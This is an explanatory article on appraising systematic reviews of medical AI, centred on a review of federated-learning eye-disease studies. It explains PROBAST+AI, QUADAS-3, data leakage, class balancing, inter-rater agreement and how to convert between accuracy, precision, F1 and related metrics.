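# Systematic reviews of medical AI: judging studies that use different metrics, mix public and private data and leave out their methods

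## What does a systematic review of medical AI do, and what can go wrong?

A systematic review is a study that finds, appraises and summarises all the research on a question, using a method that the reviewers fix in advance. Medicine has relied on these reviews for decades because single studies are often small and often disagree. The original papers in a review are called its primary studies. In medical AI, most primary studies describe a model, which is a program that has learned from past patients' images or records, and report how well it detects a disease or predicts an outcome in other patients.

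*Federated Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting Ocular Diseases in Medical Imaging* (Gulati, Guleria and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that detect eye disease. It focuses on federated learning, in which several sites, usually hospitals, train one model together by exchanging updates to the model while keeping their patients' records where they are. The review concludes that federated learning protects privacy and that the resulting models diagnose about as well as those trained the ordinary way, with all the records pooled in one place. But this conclusion depends on a dozen primary studies that measured different things on different images, and several of them do not state how the model was trained.

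### One round of federated learning

*Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider field and describes how federated learning works. A central server sends a copy of a starting model to every site, and each site trains its copy on its own patients' data. The sites then send back what changed, typically the model's adjusted internal numbers (its weights), and the server merges these into one new model using an aggregation rule. The server sends out the merged model for another round, and the cycle repeats until the model meets a stopping criterion that the team chose beforehand. In a version with no server, the sites pass the model around in a set order.

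The best-known aggregation rule, FedAvg, averages the model weights from each site. A variant called FedProx also penalises a site whose model drifts far from the shared one, which should help when patients differ a lot between sites. Even the choice between two kinds of average can change the result. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, a study of delirium prediction in eleven Austrian hospital networks, merged the hospitals' predictions rather than their model weights. A plain average scored 0.794 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weighting the hospitals by their positive cases raised the score to 0.843, close to the 0.855 of a model trained on all the records at once. A reader told only that the study "averaged across hospitals" would not know which of the two scores to expect.

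Much published research on federated learning is simulated, meaning that researchers who already hold all the data divide them into pretend sites. This is a fair way to test an algorithm, but it cannot show how real hospitals cope with unreliable connections, different record systems or legal negotiations with each other. Several of the eye studies are simulations, including the largest.

### The steps of a review

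Reviewers start with a question, and its wording shapes the answer. A usable question specifies the patients, the model, what the model is compared with, and the outcome. Gulati and colleagues posed six questions, ranging from trends in earlier reviews to the handling of unbalanced data. In one, they ask how federated learning is advantageous compared with centralised training, particularly in diagnostic accuracy. It would have been better to ask whether it is advantageous, because "how" assumes that it is.

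Next, the team searched four databases (Web of Science, Scopus, IEEE Xplore and PubMed) with a handful of keywords and accepted peer-reviewed work in English from 2017 to 2024. They excluded preprints, which keeps out work no referee has seen but also misses studies, because many researchers in this field post a preprint and never publish a peer-reviewed version.

Reviewers then screen the papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found 422 papers, removed ten duplicates and the off-topic abstracts, read 293 in full and kept 89. They excluded another 131 papers on federated learning in healthcare because the researchers had applied an existing method without changing it. That was sensible for a review of new methods, but it means the 89 papers are not a full count of studies on medical federated learning.

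Screening rules only help if the reviewers follow them. Gulati and colleagues set 2024 as the last year for included studies, yet two of the twelve federated eye studies in their tables are dated 2025. They wrote one of those two themselves, and three of the twelve overall. Online publication ahead of print may explain the dates, but reviewers set rules in advance so that readers don't have to guess why a paper was included.

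Data extraction means copying the same facts from every study into a common table, including who the patients were, what the researchers did and what they found. Mistakes happen in copying, as in the eye review, where the text lists 697,275 photographs for the largest study but one of the review's tables lists 97,275.

At the appraisal step, reviewers judge how far to believe each study's result, normally with a structured set of questions such as PROBAST+AI. Gulati and colleagues name no such tool. They instead wrote a paragraph of criticism on each study, and the criticisms vary widely in importance. For example, they criticize researchers both for not trying other aggregation rules and for not stating how many sites took part. The second criticism is more serious because the omission makes the experiment hard to interpret, while trying another rule would have been a different experiment.

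Synthesis is the last step, where reviewers work out what the studies show together. Some do a meta-analysis, which calculates a single combined estimate. Others use prose and tables, as Gulati and colleagues did, reporting each study's results in the measure that study used. Their conclusion that federated models are "comparable" to centralised ones is therefore a judgement from reading the studies, without a combined estimate to support it.

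### Well reported, unbiased and applicable

Readers of appraisals tend to confuse three judgements. Reporting quality is how completely a paper describes the study, whether or not the study was done well. Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or analysis makes its performance estimate systematically wrong. Applicability is how well the study's patients, inputs and outcomes match the reader's question.

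Suppose a team has 10,000 retinal photographs, one of each eye from 5,000 patients, and randomly sets aside a quarter of the photographs for testing. Many patients will then have one eye in the training set and the other in the test set. Because a person's two eyes look alike, the model will probably score better than it would on new patients. If the paper describes this split exactly, its reporting is excellent but its risk of bias is high. If the paper leaves the split out, the bias is just as large, but a reviewer can only rate the risk as unclear.

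A team can avoid every error of that kind and still study the wrong people. One of the three studies by Gulati's own group used 838 photographs, of which 278 showed diabetic macular oedema (a swelling at the centre of the retina), 280 showed diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) and 280 were normal. The federated model was right 96% of the time, but two in three of the photographs showed disease, whereas a screening programme sees mostly healthy eyes. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of the eye-care literature, notes that hospitals also differ in their referral thresholds, grading standards and cameras, any of which can make a sound result from one hospital irrelevant at another.

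### How researchers measure a model

Training data are the cases a model learns from. Test data are cases that researchers hold back and use only to measure the finished model. Internal validation uses test patients from the same source as the training patients. External validation is a much harder test because its patients come from a source that played no part in the model's development. The distinction can be less clear in federated studies. *Federated learning with hyper-network*, a study of microscope slides, split each hospital's data 60:15:25 for training, tuning and testing, then combined the test portions. The combined test set covers several hospitals but is still internal, because every hospital also supplied training cases.

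Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. Moving the threshold trades one against the other. *Improving Consensus Scoring of Crowdsourced Data Using the Rasch Model* contains a clean example, although the graders were crowd workers and no AI was involved. The researchers condensed the workers' grades of retinal photographs into one score per image and then tried three thresholds on the same 600 images:

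| Aim of the threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Most images correct | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity near 90% | 90.3% | 68.5% |
| Specificity near 90% | 76.6% | 90.1% |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The crowd's scores had an AUROC of 0.91. The researchers also applied each threshold to turn the scores into yes or no answers, and the AUROCs of those answers were between 0.79 and 0.84. Two reported AUROCs can therefore differ by about 0.1 even when the grading is the same.

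Precision is the share of positive calls that are right. It depends on prevalence, the share of people in a group who have the condition. At the sensitivity of 90.3% and specificity of 68.5% in the middle row of the table, precision is about 55% where 30% of patients have the disease and about 13% where 5% have it.

These definitions are enough to catch some errors. For a COVID-19 study by Kumar and others, Gulati and colleagues list, without comment, an accuracy of 98.68%, a precision of 0.830, a sensitivity of 0.987 and a specificity of 0.004. These figures cannot all describe the same yes-or-no test. A specificity of 0.004 means that the model classified nearly every healthy person as ill, so its accuracy could be 98.68% only if the test set contained almost no healthy people. But then nearly every positive result would be correct, and precision would be close to 1, not 0.830. The error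 was either in the original paper or introduced when the reviewers extracted the figures.

### Three eye studies side by side

In a four-page conference paper, *Federated Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection in a Multi-center Fundus Screening Network* (2023), Matta, Ben Hassine and colleagues simulated a federation with photographs from OPHDIAT, a French screening network. Their model detected retinopathy severe enough to refer to a specialist. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Domain Adaptation for Multi-Disease Ocular Disease Recognition* (2024), Tang and colleagues sorted eyes into seven disease categories and added random noise at each site to protect privacy. Nasajpour and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on federated transfer learning, detected and graded retinopathy using five public datasets. The last column of the table below is based on Gulati and colleagues' complaints.

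| Study | Photographs | Federated result | Result with pooled data | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matta and colleagues | 697,275 | AUROC 0.9317 (sites are screening centres), 0.9522 (sites are graders) | AUROC 0.9482 | Accuracy, sensitivity, precision, F1 |
| Tang and colleagues | 10,000 | AUROC 0.7946 and 0.7684; F1 0.8500 and 0.8512 | None in the review | Number of images per disease; learning rate, batch size, epochs, rounds |
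| Nasajpour and colleagues | About 3,000 | Accuracy 90.07% (FedAvg), 85.81% (FedProx) | Accuracy 92.19% | Number of sites, rounds, learning rate, batch size, epochs |

(Learning rate, batch size and epochs are training settings: how large a correction the model makes at each step, how many images it sees per step, and how many times it goes through the data.)

A reader can't tell from the table which model is best. AUROC and accuracy measure different things, so an AUROC of 0.93 can't be ranked against an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If nine in ten eyes are healthy, for example, a program that calls every eye healthy is 90% accurate. Tang's team has the lowest AUROC but also the hardest task, so the low figure may be weak evidence about the method. The F1 score of 0.85, which combines precision and sensitivity, may not be impressive either, because a program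 that flags everybody would get the same score in a yes-or-no problem where 74% of the cases are positive. Without the number of images per disease, a reader can't tell how much better the model is than such a program.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the task and the data stay the same. In Matta and colleagues' study, AUROC fell by 0.0165 when the simulated sites were screening centres and rose by 0.004 when they were graders, the people who had labelled the photographs. The fall is the more relevant figure for a network of hospitals. It is small, but AUROC alone isn't enough to work out how many more patients with serious retinopathy the federated model would miss at a working threshold.

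The results from Nasajpour's team are harder to reconcile with "comparable". FedAvg trailed the pooled model by 2.1 points, a gap that could be chance if the team tested on, say, 600 images. FedProx trailed by 6.4 points, misclassifying 14.2% of images against the pooled model's 7.8%. *Privacy Preserved Federated Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, an earlier student poster by Nasajpour from December 2021, reported that FedProx beat FedAvg in all cases, using the same kind of neural network on four of the same five datasets. In the later paper, FedAvg beat FedProx. The extra dataset, a different number of sites or more rounds of training might explain the change, but Gulati and colleagues could not find the settings needed to decide between these explanations.

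However, a reviewer's claim that a study left something out is also worth checking. In one table row, Gulati and colleagues criticise a breast-density study by Roth and others for omitting essential model parameters, yet they also list its batch size, learning rate, optimiser and number of rounds.

Studies like these are hard to judge together because they use different metrics and different data and leave out some of their methods. The problems with metrics and data remain even when one team runs all the tests. In *FedDAG* (2025), the researchers trained models with FedAvg and tested them on six retinopathy datasets, each from a site the model had not seen. AUROC ranged from 55.9 to 80.2 out of 100, depending only on the dataset. AUROC was almost equal on Messidor and IDRID (75.0 and 73.8), but accuracy was 56.8% on one and 43.5% on the other. Readers could look for missing methods in a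 team's code, but only ten of the 89 teams in the review by Zhang and colleagues had released their code, and none had shared a trained model.

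## How do reviewers judge whether an AI study can be trusted?

Gulati and colleagues wrote a paragraph of criticism on each eye study, so a minor criticism could look as serious as a major one. An appraisal tool helps because every assessor answers the same questions about every study. The current tool for models that predict or classify a health outcome is *PROBAST+AI* (2025), published in the BMJ by Moons, Damen and colleagues. It replaces PROBAST, a 2019 tool whose 20 questions did not cover some common practices in AI research, such as adding copies of rare cases to the data.

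The new questions came from three rounds of surveys, with 95, 144 and 131 respondents. The team normally kept a question only if at least 80% of respondents agreed with it, and 26 people then met to settle the final version. The list therefore reflects what experts agree tends to make results go wrong. Assessors work through it in four steps.

### Stating the question and classifying the study

Reviewers first define their question using PICOTS: population, index model (the model under review), comparator, outcome, timing, and setting with intended use. For the eye studies, the population might be adults with diabetes and no known eye disease, the index model one trained by federated learning, and the comparator the same model trained on pooled records. The outcome might be retinopathy serious enough to refer, the timing the day of the photograph, and the setting a screening clinic where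 a nurse takes the pictures. A study in which two thirds of the photographs show disease doesn't match this question. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a 2026 review, fixed one PICOTS for the whole review before any appraisal began, which stops reviewers from changing the question to fit the studies they find.

Next, the assessor decides whether the researchers developed a model, evaluated one, or did both. This determines which half or halves of the tool apply. Evaluation can mean measuring apparent performance, which is the model's score on the data it learned from, or carrying out internal or external validation, the two harder tests described earlier. A team that only tests an existing model needs the evaluation half, but a team that only develops one usually needs both halves because it nearly always publishes some performance figure too.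 Each model gets its own assessment, so a paper that compares a federated model with a pooled one needs two.

### The signalling questions

The third step takes most of the time. Assessors answer 16 "signalling questions" about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome, and analysis. The first three domains together contain eleven questions, which are the same for development and evaluation. Analysis has five questions for development and seven for evaluation.

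The three questions on participants cover the data source, the study design, and whether the selected patients are representative. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease*, van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues (2022) warn against testing on healthy volunteers or on too many people with advanced disease, since both groups are easy to classify and raise the score. They also cite an algorithm for diabetic retinopathy that performed poorly in Thai eye clinics with bad lighting. Moons and colleagues add fairness to this domain, because a dataset that underrepresents a group of patients can give a misleading score for that group even if the overall score is right.

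One of the four questions on predictors is whether the inputs would be available when a doctor wants the prediction. Van Smeden and colleagues describe a model meant to predict, before a heart-valve procedure, whether the patient would die in hospital, but its inputs included complications that arise after the procedure.

The outcome questions cover how researchers decided who had the condition, and whether they did so without looking at the predictors. If the second question is taken literally, the answer is "no" for a large share of imaging studies, because the label comes from the same image the model uses. A retinal photograph, for example, is usually labeled by an expert who reads that photograph. A separate eye examination would give a more independent label, but it costs more, and reviewers have to decide in advance how much to count this against a study.

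Each question can be answered yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information or not applicable. Moons and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" is the good answer. The assessor uses the answers to rate each domain as low, high or unclear, and also rates applicability against the PICOTS in the first three domains. A single "no" doesn't force a "high" rating, because the assessor must judge whether the flaw matters in that study.

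In the fourth step, assessors combine the domains into overall judgments, again with some discretion. For example, a model without external validation may be rated at high risk of bias for its analysis, but an assessor may change the overall rating to low if the dataset was large, the internal validation was sound and the other domains raised no concern.

### Why development and evaluation get separate verdicts

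In the 2019 tool, the questions about development and evaluation fed one judgment about bias. Moons and colleagues now use "quality" for development and "risk of bias" for evaluation. They compare a model to a drug, which a company manufactures once but many groups can test. In this sense, only an estimate, such as a measured performance, can be biased. Building a model isn't an estimate, so the builders can do it well or badly but not with bias.

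Judging a model's development separately from its testing matters when the two verdicts differ. For example, one team may build a model from too few patients, and a second team may then test it carefully and find an AUROC of 0.72. Readers can trust that result and conclude that the model is mediocre. If a well-built model is tested badly, nobody knows how good it is. A single "high risk of bias" label would cover both cases without showing whether the model or only the test needs to be improved.

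### One study through the analysis domain

AI studies most often need technical reading in the analysis domain, as in this invented but ordinary example. A team collects retinal photographs, ages and the latest blood-sugar results for 6,000 people with diabetes at one clinic, then drops the 1,200 people with no blood-sugar result. Of the remaining 4,800, 400 (one in twelve) have retinopathy serious enough to refer. To balance the classes, the team copies each of those 400 records until there are 11 of each, giving 4,400 records with the disease and 4,400 without. It then sets aside a random fifth of the 8,800 records as test data, trains a neural network on the rest, and reports an accuracy of 96% and an AUROC of 0.98.

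| Question, in short | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Development** | | |
| Reasonable sample size? | Probably no | 400 cases for a neural network, with no check on whether more data would help |
| Predictors handled properly? | No information | The team never states how it fed blood sugar to the network |
| Missing data handled properly? | No | It dropped a fifth of the patients |
| Recalibrated after balancing? | No | It used the network's output as it came |
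| Overfitting addressed? | Yes | It used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training |
| **Evaluation** | | |
| More than apparent performance? | Yes | It held back a fifth of the records |
| Reasonable sample size? | Probably no | Many of the test records are copies of one another |
| Missing data handled properly? | No | Same exclusions |
| Tested on data without balancing? | No | Half the test records show disease |
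| Leakage avoided? | No | It copied first and split second |
| Resampling repeated every step? | Not applicable | It used a single split |
| Suitable performance measures? | No | Accuracy and AUROC only |

The study does worst on data leakage, which means that information from the test data reached the model during development. Each diseased record in the fifth of the data used for testing has ten identical copies. Unless all ten also landed in the test set, the model saw that record during training. The chance that all ten did is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. In effect, the model saw every diseased test case during training and could score well by remembering it. No one can correct the 0.98 score, because the leak's contribution is unknown.

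If the team had split the patients first but still balanced the test data, there would be no leak, but the reported precision would be too high because precision depends on prevalence. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a precision of 90% on the balanced records but only 45% in the clinic. Balancing would not change sensitivity, specificity or AUROC, so a reviewer might still use those three.

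Balancing also distorts the model's predicted risks, so the development half includes a question on recalibration. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the network is well calibrated on the balanced data, the odds of disease it predicts will be 11 times too high in the clinic. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) has actual odds of 1 to 11, or a risk of about 8%. Developers need to correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 11.

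Finally, reviewers check which measures a study reports. Moons and colleagues list calibration, discrimination (how well the model separates people with and without the condition, usually the AUROC) and net benefit, which weighs correct referrals against needless ones. Accuracy has the weakness described earlier, since calling everybody in this clinic healthy would score 92%. The AUROC would stay the same if every predicted risk doubled, so a clinic that refers anyone above a 10% risk also needs calibration, which shows whether about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the condition.

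Dropping the 1,200 patients is harder to judge. Van Smeden and colleagues warn that leaving out people with incomplete data can make a model look better than it will be in practice. People without a recent blood test may be the ones who skip appointments, and their eyes may be worse. The team could check by comparing the dropped patients' photographs with those of the patients it kept.

A clean split by patient would have left about 80 diseased people in the test data. If the model caught 90% of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 81% to 95%. Van Smeden and colleagues say that reasonably precise testing usually takes several hundred people. There is a slight tension in the tool, because Moons and colleagues say that imprecision from a small test is not bias, but the question on sample size is in the domain that assessors rate for risk of bias.

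An assessor would rate the analysis as high concern for development and high risk of bias for evaluation. If another hospital later tested the finished model on 3,000 consecutive patients, that evaluation could be rated as low risk of bias, but the development rating would still be high concern.

### When the authors say nothing

If the same team had written only that it "balanced the classes and held out 20% for testing", nobody could tell whether it copied before or after splitting. The assessor would then answer the leakage question with "no information", which Moons and colleagues reserve for reports too thin to permit a judgment. If other details make a good practice likely, the right answer is "probably yes". A domain is rated "unclear" when missing information prevents the assessor from deciding, and an overall rating of "unclear" also means that the report was insufficient.

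Review teams turn answers into ratings by different rules, however:

- In *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, a 2025 review of kidney injury in sepsis, one unclear answer among otherwise good ones makes the domain unclear.
- In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, from 2026, any "no" or "probably no" makes the domain high risk, although Moons and colleagues say that a "no" isn't automatically decisive.
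- In *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, also from 2026, one high domain makes the overall rating high.

A study's overall risk-of-bias rating can hide missing information about its methods. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review of machine-learning models, rates one study good in three domains but unclear in its analysis, so its overall rating is "unclear". A second study's analysis was equally unclear, but its choice of participants was poor, so its overall rating is "high risk". Counting only the overall "unclear" ratings therefore underestimates how often studies left out their methods.

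Some studies leave out basic information that they could give in a single sentence. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer models, tabulates the answers to each PROBAST question. The answer to whether the researchers used an appropriate data source was "no information" for 18 of 152 newly developed models and 5 of 37 models under validation, or about one in eight overall.

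Reviewers filling in a table can easily confuse a check that a paper doesn't report with one that the researchers didn't do. *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* (Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues, 2022) marked calibration as "not reported" for 8 of 13 studies. Three of the eight concerned models that outline a haemorrhage or a tumour on a scan, which the researchers assessed by measuring how far the outline overlapped a reference outline. Calibration in the usual sense hardly applies to that task. For the other five, the researchers may have skipped the check, or done it and left it out of the paper.

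*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the older PROBAST instead of PROBAST+AI. It argued that many of the included studies predated the new tool, so a full PROBAST+AI rating would mostly measure underreporting rather than demonstrated bias. The older tool also allowed comparison with the ratings in earlier reviews. Both reasons are fair, but using an older tool does not show that a study is free of leakage. Reviewers could use the new tool and report the number of "no information" answers separately from the number of "no" answers, to distinguish underreporting from demonstrated bias.

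Before settling for "no information", reviewers should check the supplements, where authors often put training details, and then the code. Code can be better than the paper for detecting leakage, since a few lines are enough to show whether data were copied before being split into training and test sets. However, the public version may not be the one that produced the published results. Of the 13 studies in Crowson and colleagues' review, seven linked to the model or its code, and only one provided a container, a package that lets others run the software in its original environment.

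As a last resort, reviewers can write to the authors. They are more likely to get a usable answer if they ask about a specific step, such as "Did you copy the positive cases before or after you set aside the test data?", because authors can simply say yes to "Did you avoid leakage?" The reviewers should record that the answer came from a letter, and leave the rating at "no information" if nobody replies.

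Some studies' methods will remain unclear, so reviewers run a sensitivity analysis. They repeat their synthesis without those studies and see whether the result changes. For example, twelve studies of similar models might have a median AUROC of 0.91. If the median of the low-risk studies alone is 0.90, the missing details probably don't affect the conclusion. If it is 0.82, the high overall median comes mostly from studies whose methods can't be checked.

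Excluding studies at high risk of bias only works when some low-risk studies exist. Researchers who applied PROBAST to 102 published clinical prediction models rated 98 of them at high risk of bias. They then used a six-question short form to rate 556 models, and rated 527 at high risk. A reviewer in such a field would have to exclude almost every study and should probably say that the question is open.

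### Do two assessors reach the same verdict?

A rating is only useful if a second competent person would give roughly the same one. The evidence on PROBAST looks contradictory at first. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) gathered ratings from 139 reviews, 85 of them with ratings by domain for 2,477 studies. Agreement was low: kappa was between 0.04 and 0.26 for the domains and between −0.14 and 0.49 for single questions. (Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

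A later analysis of a large review of COVID-19 models found much higher agreement between assessors. It covered 2,167 PROBAST assessments by 27 pairs of assessors on 760 models (384 developments, 242 validations and 134 that combined the two). Before the assessors met to discuss their differences, agreement on the overall rating was 0.82 for developments (95% interval 0.76 to 0.89) and 0.78 for validations (0.68 to 0.88). Agreement was lower for individual domains and questions. In the meetings, assessors mostly changed answers to individual questions and never changed an overall rating.

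Part of the contrast is statistical. The COVID-19 figure is a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which can be much higher than ordinary kappa when nearly every study gets the same rating. For example, two assessors might both rate 90 of 100 studies as high risk and disagree on the other ten, with each rating five of those as high risk. They agree 90% of the time, but ordinary kappa is −0.05, because two people who each choose "high" 95% of the time would agree about that often by chance. The prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.80. Both figures are correct, but neither is evidence that the assessors can identify a good study, since they never agreed on one.

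Preparation also seems to matter. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, six raters assessed 20 studies with only the published guidance, then 22 more after training designed for the task. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged across the domains from 0.071 to 0.535 before the training and from 0.294 to 0.780 after it. Agreement on the overall rating rose by 0.405, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.630. The second batch held different studies, and the raters had practised on the first, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. The choice of statistic doesn't explain the low agreement before training, because AC1 also copes with lopsided ratings.

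The COVID-19 assessors were international experts, so their agreement may be close to the best that reviewers can expect. Other reviewers would be sensible to write down, before starting, how they will answer the questions that cause trouble. Two such questions, on sample size and blinding of the outcome, often drove the domain ratings in the COVID-19 review.

Assessors have also begun to use language models. For the suicide-risk review, ChatGPT helped to find the relevant methods in each paper and draft judgments, and two people then reviewed every judgment. This probably saves time, but because both people started from the same draft, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers would be.

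### When the model counts as a diagnostic test

A program that gives a yes-or-no result from a photograph is also a diagnostic test, and reviews of test accuracy have their own tools. QUADAS-2, long the standard one, has four domains: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard (the method that decides who truly has the disease), and flow and timing. It suits reviews of how often a finished test correctly identifies whether a patient has a condition now, but it doesn't cover how the test was developed. PROBAST+AI is better for models that predict future outcomes or estimate each patient's risk, and for reviews that also assess development.

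Many image classifiers are both diagnostic tests and prediction models, so reviewers could assess them with either QUADAS-2 or PROBAST+AI, and the choice affects which flaws come up. QUADAS-2 includes a question on whether the researchers set the decision threshold in advance. None of the 34 questions in PROBAST+AI mentions a threshold, though an assessor could raise it under performance measures. Unlike QUADAS-2, PROBAST+AI has explicit questions on data leakage and class imbalance.

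*Quadas-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues), published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in February 2026, updates QUADAS-2. The University of Bristol page for the tool recommends the new version for reviews of diagnosis, screening and staging. It replaces the flow and timing domain with an analysis domain. Reviewers first describe the ideal test accuracy trial for their question, then compare each study with it. They also rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. This should help with AI papers, where one article may contain an internal result affected by data leakage and an external result that is not.

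A separate group is working on QUADAS-AI, a version for AI systems. The group has published a protocol, but the tool doesn't appear to be out yet. Until it is, a reviewer of AI diagnostics can use QUADAS-3 and add questions on leakage.

### Do these tools fit federated studies?

Crowson and colleagues made an early attempt to assess studies of federated learning. They searched in October 2020, screened 2,171 records and kept 13 studies, leaving out any that only simulated a federation. They chose PROBAST because all the studies concerned predictive models, and they rated 6 of the 13 at high risk of bias and 6 at high concern for applicability. According to their text, only 3 studies described in detail which patients they included, but their table has a "yes" for 9. This discrepancy bears on the ratings because PROBAST covers the choice of patients, so it would help to know which count the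 assessors used.

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues called on researchers to write a checklist for federated methods. In the meantime, they recommended CLAIM, a checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, to judge whether a study is fully described, and PROBAST to judge bias. They differ from Crowson and colleagues on whether general tools are enough.

None of the signalling questions in PROBAST+AI mentions aggregation or privacy, but some of the general ones apply to federated studies. Assessors must judge whether preprocessing was similar for all participants, which is a concern when each hospital prepares its own images. The question on leakage is harder to answer in these studies, because a patient treated at two hospitals can supply training data at one and test data at the other, and a team that never pools the records may have no way to notice.

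The lack of a question on aggregation may matter less for bias than it seems to. The plain and weighted averages in the Austrian delirium study gave different scores, but if the test was sound, both scores are unbiased estimates for two different models. If a paper omits the aggregation rule, readers can't rebuild the model or judge how well the team made it, but the omission doesn't bias the performance figure. By the logic of Moons and colleagues, the aggregation rule belongs under quality of development. Privacy has even less to do with bias, since a privacy guarantee is not a performance estimate.

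The more serious gap for this literature is in how PROBAST+AI handles comparisons. Most federated papers claim that the federated model does about as well as one trained on pooled data. Assessors rate the two models separately, and no question asks whether the team put equal effort into both. A team that spends a month tuning the federated model and an afternoon on the pooled one could pass both assessments and still report a misleading difference in performance.

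Moons and colleagues describe their questions as a minimum and let assessors add more. A reviewer of federated studies could add questions about the aggregation rule, the number of sites and the stopping rule to the development half. The evaluation half also needs to ask how the team combined test results from different hospitals and whether it tuned the federated and pooled models equally.

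## Can studies be compared when they report different metrics?

Two studies can pass the same appraisal and still be hard to rank because one reports accuracy and the other F1. A reviewer can often convert one metric into the other, since most common metrics are calculated from the same four counts. True positives (TP) are people with the condition whom the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are people without the condition whom the model flags, and true negatives (TN) are those it clears. A two-by-two table of these counts is enough to calculate any metric that depends on a single threshold. Papers often leave the table out, so reviewers have to rebuild it.

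### One model, two groups of patients

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and a team tests it on 1,000 patients. If half of them have the disease, the results are 450 true positives (TP), 50 false negatives (FN), 400 true negatives (TN) and 100 false positives (FP). If only 5% have it, they are 45 TP, 5 FN, 760 TN and 190 FP. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both tests, but some of the model's other scores change a great deal. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, a 2025 review by Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, lists the formulas below. The last column is for a program that calls everybody healthy.

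| Metric | Formula | 50% diseased | 5% diseased | "Always healthy", 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.82 | 0.19 | Undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.70 | 0.36 | Undefined |
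| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and F1 follow directly from sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence *p*:

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity

F1 = 2*p* × sensitivity / [*p* × (1 + sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

Accuracy is therefore always between specificity and sensitivity, and it barely moved here because the two are close together. F1 fell sharply because there are now 19 healthy people for each sick one. They add false positives, and the F1 formula leaves out the true negatives among them. The baseline is a program that flags everybody. Its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the prevalence, so it also falls, from 0.67 at the higher prevalence to 0.10 at the lower.

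Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) make this point with the same sensitivity and specificity in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*. They prefer balanced accuracy or expected cost (a weighted count of the two kinds of error) for comparisons across datasets. MCC also varies with prevalence, despite its reputation for being robust, as Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues point out in a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*. Its value halves in this example.

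The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but Cabitza and colleagues warn that both can shift between settings, along with the mix of cases. Converting every study to a common prevalence removes the arithmetic effect of prevalence but not these other differences.

### Rebuilding the two-by-two table

Solving the accuracy formula for prevalence gives

prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

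Reconstructing a study's counts from its reported metrics can work very well. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as its worked case. Among 894 women, at a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 0.954, a specificity of 0.643 and an accuracy of 0.794. Prevalence equals (accuracy − specificity)/(sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.151/0.311, or 48.6%. That means 434 women had cancer and 460 did not. Applying the sensitivity and specificity to these groups gives 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 296 true negatives and 164 false positives, which exactly match the counts in the paper.

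Those figures had three decimals, and sensitivity and specificity were 0.31 apart. In the example with 1,000 patients, the gap is 0.10. The exact accuracy at the lower prevalence is 0.805, from which the formula correctly gives 5%. With accuracy rounded to 0.81, it gives 10%. If sensitivity and specificity are also rounded to two decimals, the true prevalence could be anything from 0 to 20%. A reviewer should divide the possible rounding error by the gap between sensitivity and specificity before trusting the answer. When the two are equal, accuracy is the same at every prevalence, so the formula can't recover the prevalence. It's simpler to use the number of diseased patients in the test data, if the paper states it.

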